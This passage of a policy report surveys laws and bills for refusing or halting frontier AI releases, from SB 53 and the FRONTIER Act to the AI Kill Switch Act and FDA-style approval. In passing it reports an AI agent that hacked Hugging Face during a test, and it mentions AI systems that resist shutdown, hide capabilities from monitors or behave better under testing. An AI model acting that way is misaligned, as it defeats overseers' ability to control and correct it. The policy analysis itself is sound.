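| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Required | Required |
| Release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule |

SB 53 still allows one kind of refusal, by the developer itself. A framework must explain how the developer uses its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy a model, and the developer must follow what it publishes. If it writes that it will never release a model that can design a biological weapon, and then releases one, the attorney general can sue. But the developer chooses the wording, can change it if it publishes its reasons, and can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

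With these amendments, supporters of a release ban lost a way for the state to act on a developer's risk report. A transparency law can still reveal that a model is dangerous, and this may be enough if customers, investors or journalists react. Under the earlier texts, a published assessment showing an unreasonable risk would have been evidence for a court, whereas a developer that accurately discloses the same risk under SB 53 has complied with the law.

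### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal for a power to refuse is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

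The trigger requires a risk to be "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". A model that could foreseeably help someone build a biological weapon next year arguably presents that risk today, even if no attack is close. The text would therefore let a secretary act early, though a cautious one might read the phrase narrowly.

The secretary can issue a *provisional order* on a preliminary judgment. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent, in which case the secretary must explain the urgency in writing. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To issue a *final order*, which lasts 90 days, the secretary must make a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

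Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, by 10 April at the latest. At the hearing, the developer can see the information behind the order, and the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports it. If the secretary does so and issues a final order on 15 April, the day the provisional one would lapse, that order can keep the model offline until 14 July without a renewal.

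The burden is therefore on the government, as it would have been under SB 1047. The burden is lighter because the secretary who issued the order also decides the hearing or picks the officer who runs it. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

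Commerce's export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order that short would normally have ended before any court could hear the case, so Anthropic would have gained little from the right to sue and more from the rules on what an order must contain. The secretary would have had to describe the danger, state the criteria for lifting the order, and say how the company could fix the problem, if a fix existed. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The secretary would also have had to lift the order once those criteria were met or the danger had passed, which would have made it harder to keep the order in place until the company made unrelated promises.

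Section 8 gives the secretary the power to refuse, because it doesn't require identifying a fix before issuing an order. Willfully violating an order could bring up to ten years in prison, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day.

An order would be much less effective against a model whose weights are already public. It binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Someone who has downloaded the model and runs it alone doesn't seem to fit any of these categories.

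### Would the Act prevent another surprise order?

Under the bill, section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on that ground in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask a court to declare it so.

The exclusivity clause depends on the government's stated ground, so the government might have more freedom to act against a moderate danger than a catastrophic one. In June, Commerce relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws, that risk was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A future secretary could say that an export control addresses a smaller or different danger and so falls outside the Act. To bring the order under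 the clause, the developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

The FRONTIER Act would also limit the states. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and an Illinois law, SB 315, as the kind of statute the bill aims to displace. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They also couldn't require certification or any other approval before release where the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't clearly prohibit a plain ban on unreasonably risky releases, like the one in SB 1047, so a state might still be able to pass one.

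In place of those laws, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to judge whether their safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An unfavourable judgment would not by itself block a release. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who could decide whether to issue an order.

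### Two other bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a similar power to the secretary of homeland security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after news of the Hugging Face hack. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. The secretary could order them to use it after a "covered incident", such as a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding a capability from its monitors, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

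The secretary would therefore have to wait for an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows an order based on risk alone. Waiting makes a mistaken shutdown less likely and a late one more likely. But some qualifying incidents are warning signs rather than disasters, so an order could still come before anyone was hurt.

The bill might not clearly cover the OpenAI incident that preceded it. Its definition of covered incidents excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said its agent hacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The government could argue that the exemption is for tests in a controlled environment, and that the agent had left it. Congress could settle this by stating that activity no longer counts as testing once the system affects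 outsiders.

An order under the Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and a request not answered within five days would count as denied. The developer could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would reach a judge sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the government, unlike under that act, would never have to renew its finding. Ignoring an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

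The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without taking part. A developer that deployed one anyway would owe at least $1 million a day. Unlike medicines approval, the ban depends only on whether the developer participates and hands over the information the department asks for. The bill doesn't tell the department to keep a system off the market for failing the tests, so a developer could cooperate fully, get alarming results and still release the model. Congress would receive the evidence and could decide later whether to legislate.

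None of these bills has become law. Mills reports that there are competing bills, including one from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026 that would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. For now, a commerce secretary who wanted to stop a release would have to rely on older powers such as export law.

### Filing before launch in China

In China, the developer of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before the public can use the service. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required this since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, oversees the process, and a developer that can't complete the filing can't lawfully offer the service to the public.

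In practice, this makes the filing much more like an approval than the EU's notification is. Its purpose also differs, because the measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and the authorities can refuse a chatbot for its political answers as well as for its safety. The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model or uses it internally without offering it to the public in China. The Chinese system shows that a government can require companies to get permission before releasing a chatbot, but it provides much less evidence about whether regulators could reliably identify a catastrophic risk.

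### The powers side by side

| Law or bill | Default | What triggers a refusal | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU banned practices | Unlawful | The system or use fits the ban | Legislators, with authorities applying the ban | Until legislators change the Act |
| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Unlawful until the provider completes the assessment | A breach, or a danger found later | National authorities | Until the provider fixes the problem |
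| EU general-purpose models | Lawful | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No fixed limit |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and the first RAISE bill | Lawful unless the risk is unreasonable | An unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer, then a court | While the risk remains unreasonable |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Lawful | None | The developer | Not applicable |
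| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Lawful | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Lawful | A covered incident | Homeland security secretary | No fixed limit |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Unlawful until the developer joins the testing programme | Failure to take part | Congress, with the Energy Department running the programme | Until the developer takes part |
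| Chinese filing rules | Unlawful to offer to the public | An incomplete or unsuccessful filing | Cyberspace Administration | Until the filing succeeds |

Among the laws in force, only China's requires developers to wait for an official's decision before launching a general-purpose chatbot. The European Commission could in principle intervene just as early, but it would have to know about the model, make a preliminary finding of a breach and act before the developer released it.

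## Why does AI policy usually assume that the model will be deployed?

Most AI laws don't make developers wait for permission, and Kaminski traces this to the kind of law that legislators chose. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she argues that when legislators treat the harms of AI as risks to assess and reduce, they have already decided that people will build and use AI, which she calls a "significant normative choice." Her argument is persuasive about what the choice involves but explains less fully why legislators keep making it, for which there are at least six competing explanations.

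### The light version of risk regulation

Kaminski sorts the tools of risk regulation into three groups. Precautionary tools, such as bans and licences, keep a technology out of use until it seems safe enough. Assessment and mitigation tools require someone to study the risks and reduce them. Post-market tools, such as monitoring and recalls, apply once people are using the product.

Kaminski compared five texts: the EU's data protection law, the draft of its AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, a bill in Washington State, and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). All five relied mainly on assessment and mitigation. Few contained bans, none would have created a true licensing system, and most gave injured people no new way to get compensation. The texts also made little use of kill switches or of thresholds at which an operator must shut a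 system down. Kaminski calls this risk regulation "lite", partly because companies do much of the assessing themselves. The EU's Act is stricter than that label suggests, since it bans some uses and provides for recalls, but it doesn't require a licence either.

Risk regulation also comes in at least four models, which leave different amounts of room for refusal. Suppose a state wants software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud. Under the quantitative model, which American agencies developed between the 1960s and 1980s, officials would estimate how many honest claimants the software would accuse and weigh that harm against the money saved. Under the model behind NEPA, they would publish a study so that the public could debate the plan first. Under a British model from 2005, a regulator would rate the software as high, medium or low risk and focus its inspections on high-risk software.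 Under enterprise risk management, the company would look for problems, fix them and repeat the process.

A cost-benefit study can conclude that a system should not be deployed, and a NEPA study has to consider the option of doing nothing. Risk scoring, as in the British model, and enterprise risk management mostly determine how closely someone watches a system already in use. Kaminski traces the EU's AI Act to the British model and the NIST framework to enterprise risk management, so two of the most influential texts on AI come from the models that leave the least room for refusal.

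The word "techno-correctionist" comes from Eaglin's *When Critical Race Theory Enters the Law & Technology Frame* (2021), where she credits the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa. Eaglin was criticising legal scholarship, not legislation. Her main example is software that some judges consult at sentencing to predict whether a convicted person will offend again. Scholars had debated whether the software was transparent, whether it treated racial groups equally, and how to present its scores so that judges would follow them. Eaglin objects that much of this work assumed that criminal justice problems had a numerical solution.

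Kaminski finds the same habit in medicine. In 2019 researchers showed that an algorithm used by American hospitals and insurers to choose patients for extra care was overlooking sick Black patients. It used past spending to measure need, and less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The error cut the number of Black patients it identified by more than half. The researchers recommended a better measure instead of an end to the algorithm. That was probably sensible, because a better measure could fix the fault they had found. Correcting a system is a mistake only when the system shouldn't be in use at all, but a habit of correction makes it easy to skip asking whether it should be. In *Racializing Algorithms*, Eaglin (2023) doesn't simply favour bans, either, but rejects the idea that adjusting algorithms and abolishing them are the only options.

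### Six explanations

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were right | How well documented it is |
|---|---|---|
| Software was already lawful | Refusals need new laws, which tend to follow disasters | The legal default is a fact, but its influence on legislators is an inference |
| A general-purpose model has no single use to judge | Legislators ban uses and leave models alone | Documented in scholarship and in one governor's veto |
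| No accepted test could justify a refusal | Officials hesitate even where they have the power | Documented for companies, mostly conjecture for governments |
| Governments and companies fear losing to rivals | They avoid restrictions that rivals don't share | The motive is documented, but its effect on particular laws is not |
| Industry shaped the agenda | Laws resemble what companies already do | The resemblance is documented, but what legislators would otherwise have done is conjecture |
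| People believe the technology is inevitable | Officials don't seek powers to stop it | Mostly conjecture |

### Lawful until somebody forbids it

Selling software required no permission when language models arrived, so developers could release them without any action by legislators. American medicines could also be sold without permission until the poisonings of 1937. If this explanation is right, we should expect the law to stay permissive until AI causes a comparable disaster.

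Some software does need permission, though. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* mentions more than 30 AI algorithms that the FDA had approved for clinical use. The FDA already had authority over medical devices, so it didn't matter that these were software. Inertia also can't explain why legislatures in California and New York passed bans on unreasonably risky releases, which their governors then rejected.

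The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Fable 5 shows that a refusal doesn't always need a new statute. But the order rested on a disputed reading of export law, and the members of Congress who have since proposed emergency powers evidently don't want to depend on that reading again. A new licensing law might face a constitutional challenge.

### No single use to judge

A medicines regulator judges a drug for the uses on its label. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, argue that a generative model has no similarly defined set of uses to judge. A hiring tool has one task, and a tester can compare its predictions with known outcomes. But one language model may write children's stories, draft contracts and help with programming, each with its own risks. These uses mostly share technical features of the model, such as the amount of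 computing used to train it. A law aimed at the model therefore tends to rely on a measure that is easy to check but only loosely related to harm.

This explanation fits the record fairly well. The EU bans particular uses of AI but not the models themselves, and Governor Newsom complained that SB 1047 applied regardless of whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting.

However, the argument is stronger against approving a model than against refusing one. A regulator would have to consider every use to find a model safe for everything, but one sufficiently bad use may be enough to refuse it. If a model reliably helped untrained people make a pandemic virus, officials could refuse it without studying its other uses. Commerce reasoned in roughly this way in June, when it restricted two general-purpose models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. The order also cut people off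 from every harmless use, which is the real drawback of refusing a general-purpose model.

### A missing test

A refusal is easier to defend if a test has found something dangerous. In February, Anthropic (2026) described how hard it is to get such a result. Its models had passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk of the models helping someone build a weapon was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

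Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes a "grey zone" in which the evidence shows neither that risks are low nor that they are high, and he expects AI to stay in it for a long time.

When test results are ambiguous, whether a model is deployed depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the rule for medicines, ambiguous biology results would count against release. Anthropic responded to such results in May 2025 by switching on stronger safeguards, because it couldn't rule out the danger. A missing test therefore leads to deployment only where use is lawful by default, as with the EU's high-risk systems.

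Even under that default, officials will sometimes refuse a model without an accepted test, as the June order shows.

### How companies wrote rules for themselves

Anthropic published the first *responsible scaling policy* in September 2023. The policy made if-then commitments. If a model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stronger protection against misuse and theft. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

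If-then policies also appealed to some people who wanted AI development to slow down. *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that these policies gave companies and governments something specific to adopt, unlike general calls for a pause. Anthropic's original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

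Even with that clause, the policy was mainly about how to deploy a model. If a model had a dangerous capability, the company needed safeguards before it could go ahead. It would have had to stop only for as long as it couldn't build them.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause on its own. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its protections against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the industry.

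Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its precautions match theirs. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless rivals, when a pause might matter most.

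The change was smaller than it looked, because the earlier policy contained an escape clause. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

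The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. In exchange for the flexibility, the company now publishes a risk report every three to six months in which it explains why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably because of this openness, but they doubt that people would be as alarmed by a company admitting to unacceptable risk in a report as by a company stopping.

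Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. A company can change a limit it sets for itself much more easily than one in a statute.

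### Rivals

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if the careful ones stop, they leave the careless ones to set the pace and can no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each of its three rivals has a 3 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. If the careful company stops, the total falls to 8.7 percent. But if losing its research and example raises each rival's risk to 3.5 percent, the total rises to 10.1 percent. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how much safer its presence makes its competitors. Nobody has measured this, and the company has an interest in believing that the effect is large.

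Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. If they are right, that is a good reason to give a government the power to refuse, since it could stop all the companies in its jurisdiction at once. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for strong rules.

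Governments face the same problem with each other, especially the United States with China. The competitive motive is well documented. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Anthropic cites the political shift towards competitiveness as one reason its old policy no longer worked.

Competition's effect on the law is harder to establish, because fear of a rival can also lead to refusals. Commerce justified the June order partly as a way to keep American models from foreign military intelligence services. Yet the same administration had made it easier to sell advanced chips to China, which is hard to explain if its main fear was losing to China. China also has a permission rule, although its concerns are partly political. Competition doesn't rule out a permission rule, but it may make governments unwilling to accept a slow one.

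### Who shaped the agenda

Laws on frontier AI resemble what companies were already doing. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic says is what its own policy was meant to encourage. Karnofsky hoped voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best available if it was weak. California's SB 53 ended up close to that minimum, since developers write their own limits under it.

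The Knight Institute essay warned that if nobody worked out how democratic regulation of AI would operate in practice, private companies would probably govern it instead. Its example was the body Facebook set up to review its content decisions. AI companies' safety frameworks are a better example, because legislators later built statutes around them.

There is much less evidence that industry prevented something stricter. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, but Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing it, and we can't tell what he would have done without their opposition. The if-then idea didn't come only from companies. Karnofsky developed it in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic has asked for a government veto, so not every company opposes one. Industry influence explains the form of the transparency laws better than it explains the absence of a government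 veto.

### Is the technology inevitable?

Asking whether to deploy AI seems pointless to anyone who thinks it will be deployed regardless. In *Regulating AI*, an interview published by the free-market American Enterprise Institute, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss AI as something that isn't going away and that people will have to adapt to. Nobody knows how much such beliefs influence legislators, because a politician who thinks AI is unstoppable can easily give a different reason for not trying to stop it.

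A technology that works doesn't always end up being used. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly rejected it in a 1978 referendum and it never opened. The United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and the ban outlasted Concorde. A legal article that Kaminski cites describes the 1997 treaty against landmines as the first agreement to ban a weapon already in wide use. Dozens of countries prohibit pregnancies with genetically edited embryos.

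The Technology Liberation Front post quotes the author J. Storrs Hall, a critic of regulation who thinks it "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. If he is right, governments can hold back even a technology with large benefits, and it is hard to argue that no government could hold back AI.

These technologies were in some ways easier to refuse than AI, though. Power stations and airliners are large and hard to hide, Austrians could get electricity from other sources, and few couples need an edited embryo. Demand for AI is much stronger, and anyone can copy published weights.

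The shutdown of Fable 5 shows that a government can stop people from using a model that runs on its developer's computers. But the shutdown was short, and Commerce hadn't tried to stop companies from building similar models, so the episode is weak evidence about whether governments could hold back a whole class of AI.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. If officials expect a technology to spread whatever they do, they have no reason to create a power to refuse it. By the time they want that power, businesses and voters may depend on the technology, as Collingridge warned.

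### The case for the default

In the Technology Liberation Front post, Adam Thierer defends the permissive default. He calls it *permissionless innovation*, meaning that people may generally try new technologies and business models without asking first. He argues that developers constantly change AI systems and that most faults appear only in use, so a precautionary rule may delay harmless products and still miss the problems that matter. Courts, recalls and consumer protection law, he says, can deal with many harms afterwards.

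But Thierer makes an exception for some dangers, including those that are irreversible or catastrophic. He thinks precaution is the right default for autonomous weapons, and perhaps for some police profiling. So he and the people who want a power to refuse frontier models disagree less about the principle than about whether those models fall under the exception. He wrote this in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, and considered the vast majority of AI far less dangerous than weapons.

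Bronwyn Howell, who studies the regulation of new technologies, objects to comparing AI with medicines. Researchers testing a drug know that the people at risk are those who take it, and have some idea what dose would be dangerous. Nobody has a full list of what an AI model can do, and a developer who publishes a model doesn't control what others build with it. Howell fears that regulators will therefore guard against the dangers of an older technology. Her example is the rule that someone carrying a flag had to walk in front of a motor car. She says the rule came from experience with runaway horses, and that pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of learning how cars behaved.

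However, not knowing the possible harms favours release only if people can easily correct their mistakes. Howell also cites a Stanford count of 123 incidents of AI causing harm in 2023, very few compared with how often people used it. This is some evidence that everyday use was mostly safe, although many incidents probably went unreported. It is little evidence about the risk of rare disasters, because a disaster enters the count only after it has happened.

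Regulators could also refuse particular uses instead of models, as Wang and Barocas recommend. They want regulators to look beyond the AI system to everything else that has to happen before a harm occurs. For example, someone making a biological weapon needs materials as well as instructions, so companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their customers. Screening would help whether the instructions came from any AI model or from a book.

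Restrictions on uses work best when the user is a bank, hospital or police force that an inspector can visit. If the law forbids banks from letting a model decide who gets a loan, most banks will obey, and everyone else can keep using the model. An anonymous criminal who is already breaking the law has little reason to obey one more prohibition. A model can also cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. When OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face during an internal test, there was no customer whose use a regulator could have forbidden. To prevent such an incident, a regulator would need authority over the model itself or over how its developer tests it.

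## Would approval of the medicines kind work for frontier AI?

An agency with authority over models themselves could approve or refuse each one, much as the FDA does with drugs. In 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus recommended to Congress an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) identified the conditions that make approval practical for medicines and looked for them in frontier AI. They concluded that some of the most important conditions might not exist yet but could develop.

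### How a model differs from a drug

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. An AI model is much easier to change. Its developer can *fine-tune* it (train it further for some purpose), and other companies can connect it to tools that let it do more. Any of these changes can alter the risk, so an agency would have to decide which ones need a new approval. Requiring approval for every change would fill the agency's time with trivial updates, but requiring it for too few would let a developer get a weak model approved and then strengthen it.

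The FDA already faces a milder version of this problem with medical software. According to Guha, Lawrence and colleagues in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, it had approved more than 500 AI devices by October 2022. It has begun to let manufacturers describe some future updates in advance so that the original approval covers them. Describing updates in advance is easier for a device that only reads X-rays than for a frontier model, which researchers call "taskless" because it has no single use.

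The possible harms of AI are also much less certain than those of drugs. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so they know what to measure and what effects tend to follow. With AI, even the list of harms may be incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell compare *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, with the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

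A model may also behave better in a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell point to the concern that training might encourage advanced models to do this. Such a model could pass an agency's tests without being safe.

A bad drug mostly harms the patients who take it, but a model can harm people who have never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack in another country. A patient's consent and a doctor's supervision therefore have no real equivalent, and one country's refusal protects its people less if another country allows the model. A model can also be dangerous even if it never reaches the market, because a thief who copied its weights could use them straight away, whereas few people would want to steal a failed drug.

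Finally, more organisations share the work of bringing an AI model into use. The company that trains a model may sell it to a second company that builds a product and chooses the safeguards. An agency might want to approve the second company's decisions too, but that company often can't test the model properly because the developer keeps the necessary information secret. Licensed doctors, pharmacists and insurers help to enforce the FDA's decisions about medicines, but AI has few equivalents.

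Even with that help, the FDA struggles to enforce testing once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Banking regulators watch companies more closely, but this takes a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the enforcement team at the EU's AI Office has 38 people.

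### Why approval could still work

Carpenter and Ezell do not think these problems make approval impossible. American drug regulation also began without a general approval requirement. The 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, and Congress added approval later, after disasters and decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics. Lighter rules for AI, such as registering models and reporting incidents, could help regulators learn how to define a product and which tests are informative.

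Frontier AI also has features that would help an agency. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it, and the expense limits the number of companies to watch. A strict regulator wouldn't necessarily drive development to laxer countries permanently. European drug regulators were once less demanding than the FDA, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider them stricter than the FDA.

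The history of drug regulation is only partly reassuring, because Congress acted only after the poisonings of 1937. Society could recover from those deaths and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, in which case learning by experience would come too late. In their view, the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. More political will would help with enforcement, but it wouldn't produce those indicators.

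### A design borrowed from aviation

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan for approval, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The plan would cover any model whose planned training would use more computing power than a high threshold.

| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will grow, and proof of agreed safety and security measures | Grants or withholds a Training Authorization |
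| During training | A plan of experiments, one or more for each requirement | Monitors the training and lists the requirements for legal deployment, called the Certification Basis |
| After training | Results of the experiments | Verifies the results and checks them against each requirement |
| Deployment | Continuing safety and security measures | Issues a deployment card that states how the developer may deploy the model |

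The regulator might require that people with no training in biology get no further towards making a virus with the model than with a search engine. The developer could then propose a trial with 200 volunteers, randomly giving half of them the model and the other half a search engine. Experts would score the volunteers' plans without knowing who had the model. The regulator would agree to the method and the passing score before seeing any results, so neither side could change the standard afterwards.

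Most of the regulator's power to refuse would come from setting the requirements. If no known safeguard could meet a requirement, the model would stay off the market. But the regulator would write the list with the developer during training, so it would have to anticipate dangers in an unfinished model. Salvador proposes that developers estimate a model's abilities at checkpoints during training, partly to find out how predictable its progress is. If an unexpected ability appeared at the end, the regulator would need authority to add a requirement, and the plan would then give the developer less certainty.

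Salvador doesn't think the system could start immediately. Researchers first need better tests, policymakers need to begin specifying what makes a model ready to deploy, and someone has to find a way to track large amounts of computing power. By the time approval begins, the country would also need a better way to identify risky models than a computing threshold. It would need protection for whistleblowers, since a developer could otherwise deploy a model internally without telling anyone, and a regulator that can keep secrets, so that rivals can't get a developer's trade secrets through the agency.

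Salvador recommends the FAA's approach partly because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication, with more than ten million flights a year. This figure leaves out the 346 people who died in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 because both happened abroad, but the FAA had certified that aircraft. Aviation regulators also had decades of crash investigations to learn from, whereas nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

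### Could an agency run it?

Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, doubt that the United States has the institutions for a licensing system. A licensing agency would have to define criteria, review applications, watch for unlicensed models and revoke licences, and the government already has trouble hiring and keeping technical staff. A single AI agency might also duplicate the work of existing regulators, such as the FDA, without their knowledge of each field.

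Regulators may also have to review a growing number of models. As developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing, more of them can build a model that deserves review, and fewer of those models cross a fixed computing threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Licensing companies by size would be even less reliable. One Senate proposal covered only AI companies that already had many users and large sales, so it would have missed OpenAI just before ChatGPT's release.

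Guha and colleagues also ask whether refusing a model would prevent the harm. Writing about the models of 2023, they found that the pointers students had got from chatbots for creating a pandemic were similar to those on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and materials might do more good. The comparison is weaker now, and Anthropic has said it can no longer make a strong case that its models pose little biological risk. An agency should still repeat the comparison for each dangerous ability, because refusing a model does little good if people can easily get the same help elsewhere.

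Guha and colleagues suggest starting with *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies try new products under supervision while the regulator learns how to judge them. A sandbox would help the regulator work out what evidence to ask for, but it wouldn't by itself stop a company that stayed outside it.

### Five conditions for a workable refusal

| Condition | New medicine | Model on its developer's computers | Open-weight model |
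|---|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule with a stated dose and use | Changes with updates and tools | Anyone can change it |
| Tests that predict harm | Good for common injuries, weaker for rare ones | Can find dangerous abilities but rarely rule them out | Must also cover what others could turn it into |
| Containment before approval | Mostly limited to people in trials | Staff may use it, and spies may steal it | The same until publication |
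| Ability to recall | Good, though withdrawal can be slow | Very good, unless someone has stolen the weights | None |
| No easy substitute | Usually met, because rivals can't legally sell the same drug | May hold for only a few quarters | May hold for only a few quarters |

Medicines don't fully meet these conditions. A company distributed thalidomide to American doctors while the FDA was still considering it, and Makena stayed on sale for years after its confirmatory trial failed. A hosted model is easier to recall than a drug, because its developer can switch off every copy within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The ease of recall is a reason to accept somewhat weaker tests for hosted models, provided that someone would notice the danger before it did much damage.

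Open-weight models fail the recall condition completely. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if they target the right chokepoints. An agency could, for example, control chip sales or the companies that host models, but neither measure would stop someone who already had the weights and enough hardware from running them.

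The lack of a substitute is the hardest condition for a single country to meet. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that if an open model can roughly match the leading ones within a few quarters, parts of the model market are becoming commoditized.

Suppose an American agency takes the FDA's usual ten months to review an American model, and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable open model six months into the review. The substitute would have been free to download for four months by the time the agency decided. The foreign developer might take longer if a refusal kept it from copying the American model through distillation. Even so, an agency would have to work much faster than the FDA for a refusal to have much effect.

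Truth on the Market argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims, and recognise that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to detect abuse. This is a strong argument against trying to keep an ability out of the world permanently, but a few months' delay can still be valuable.

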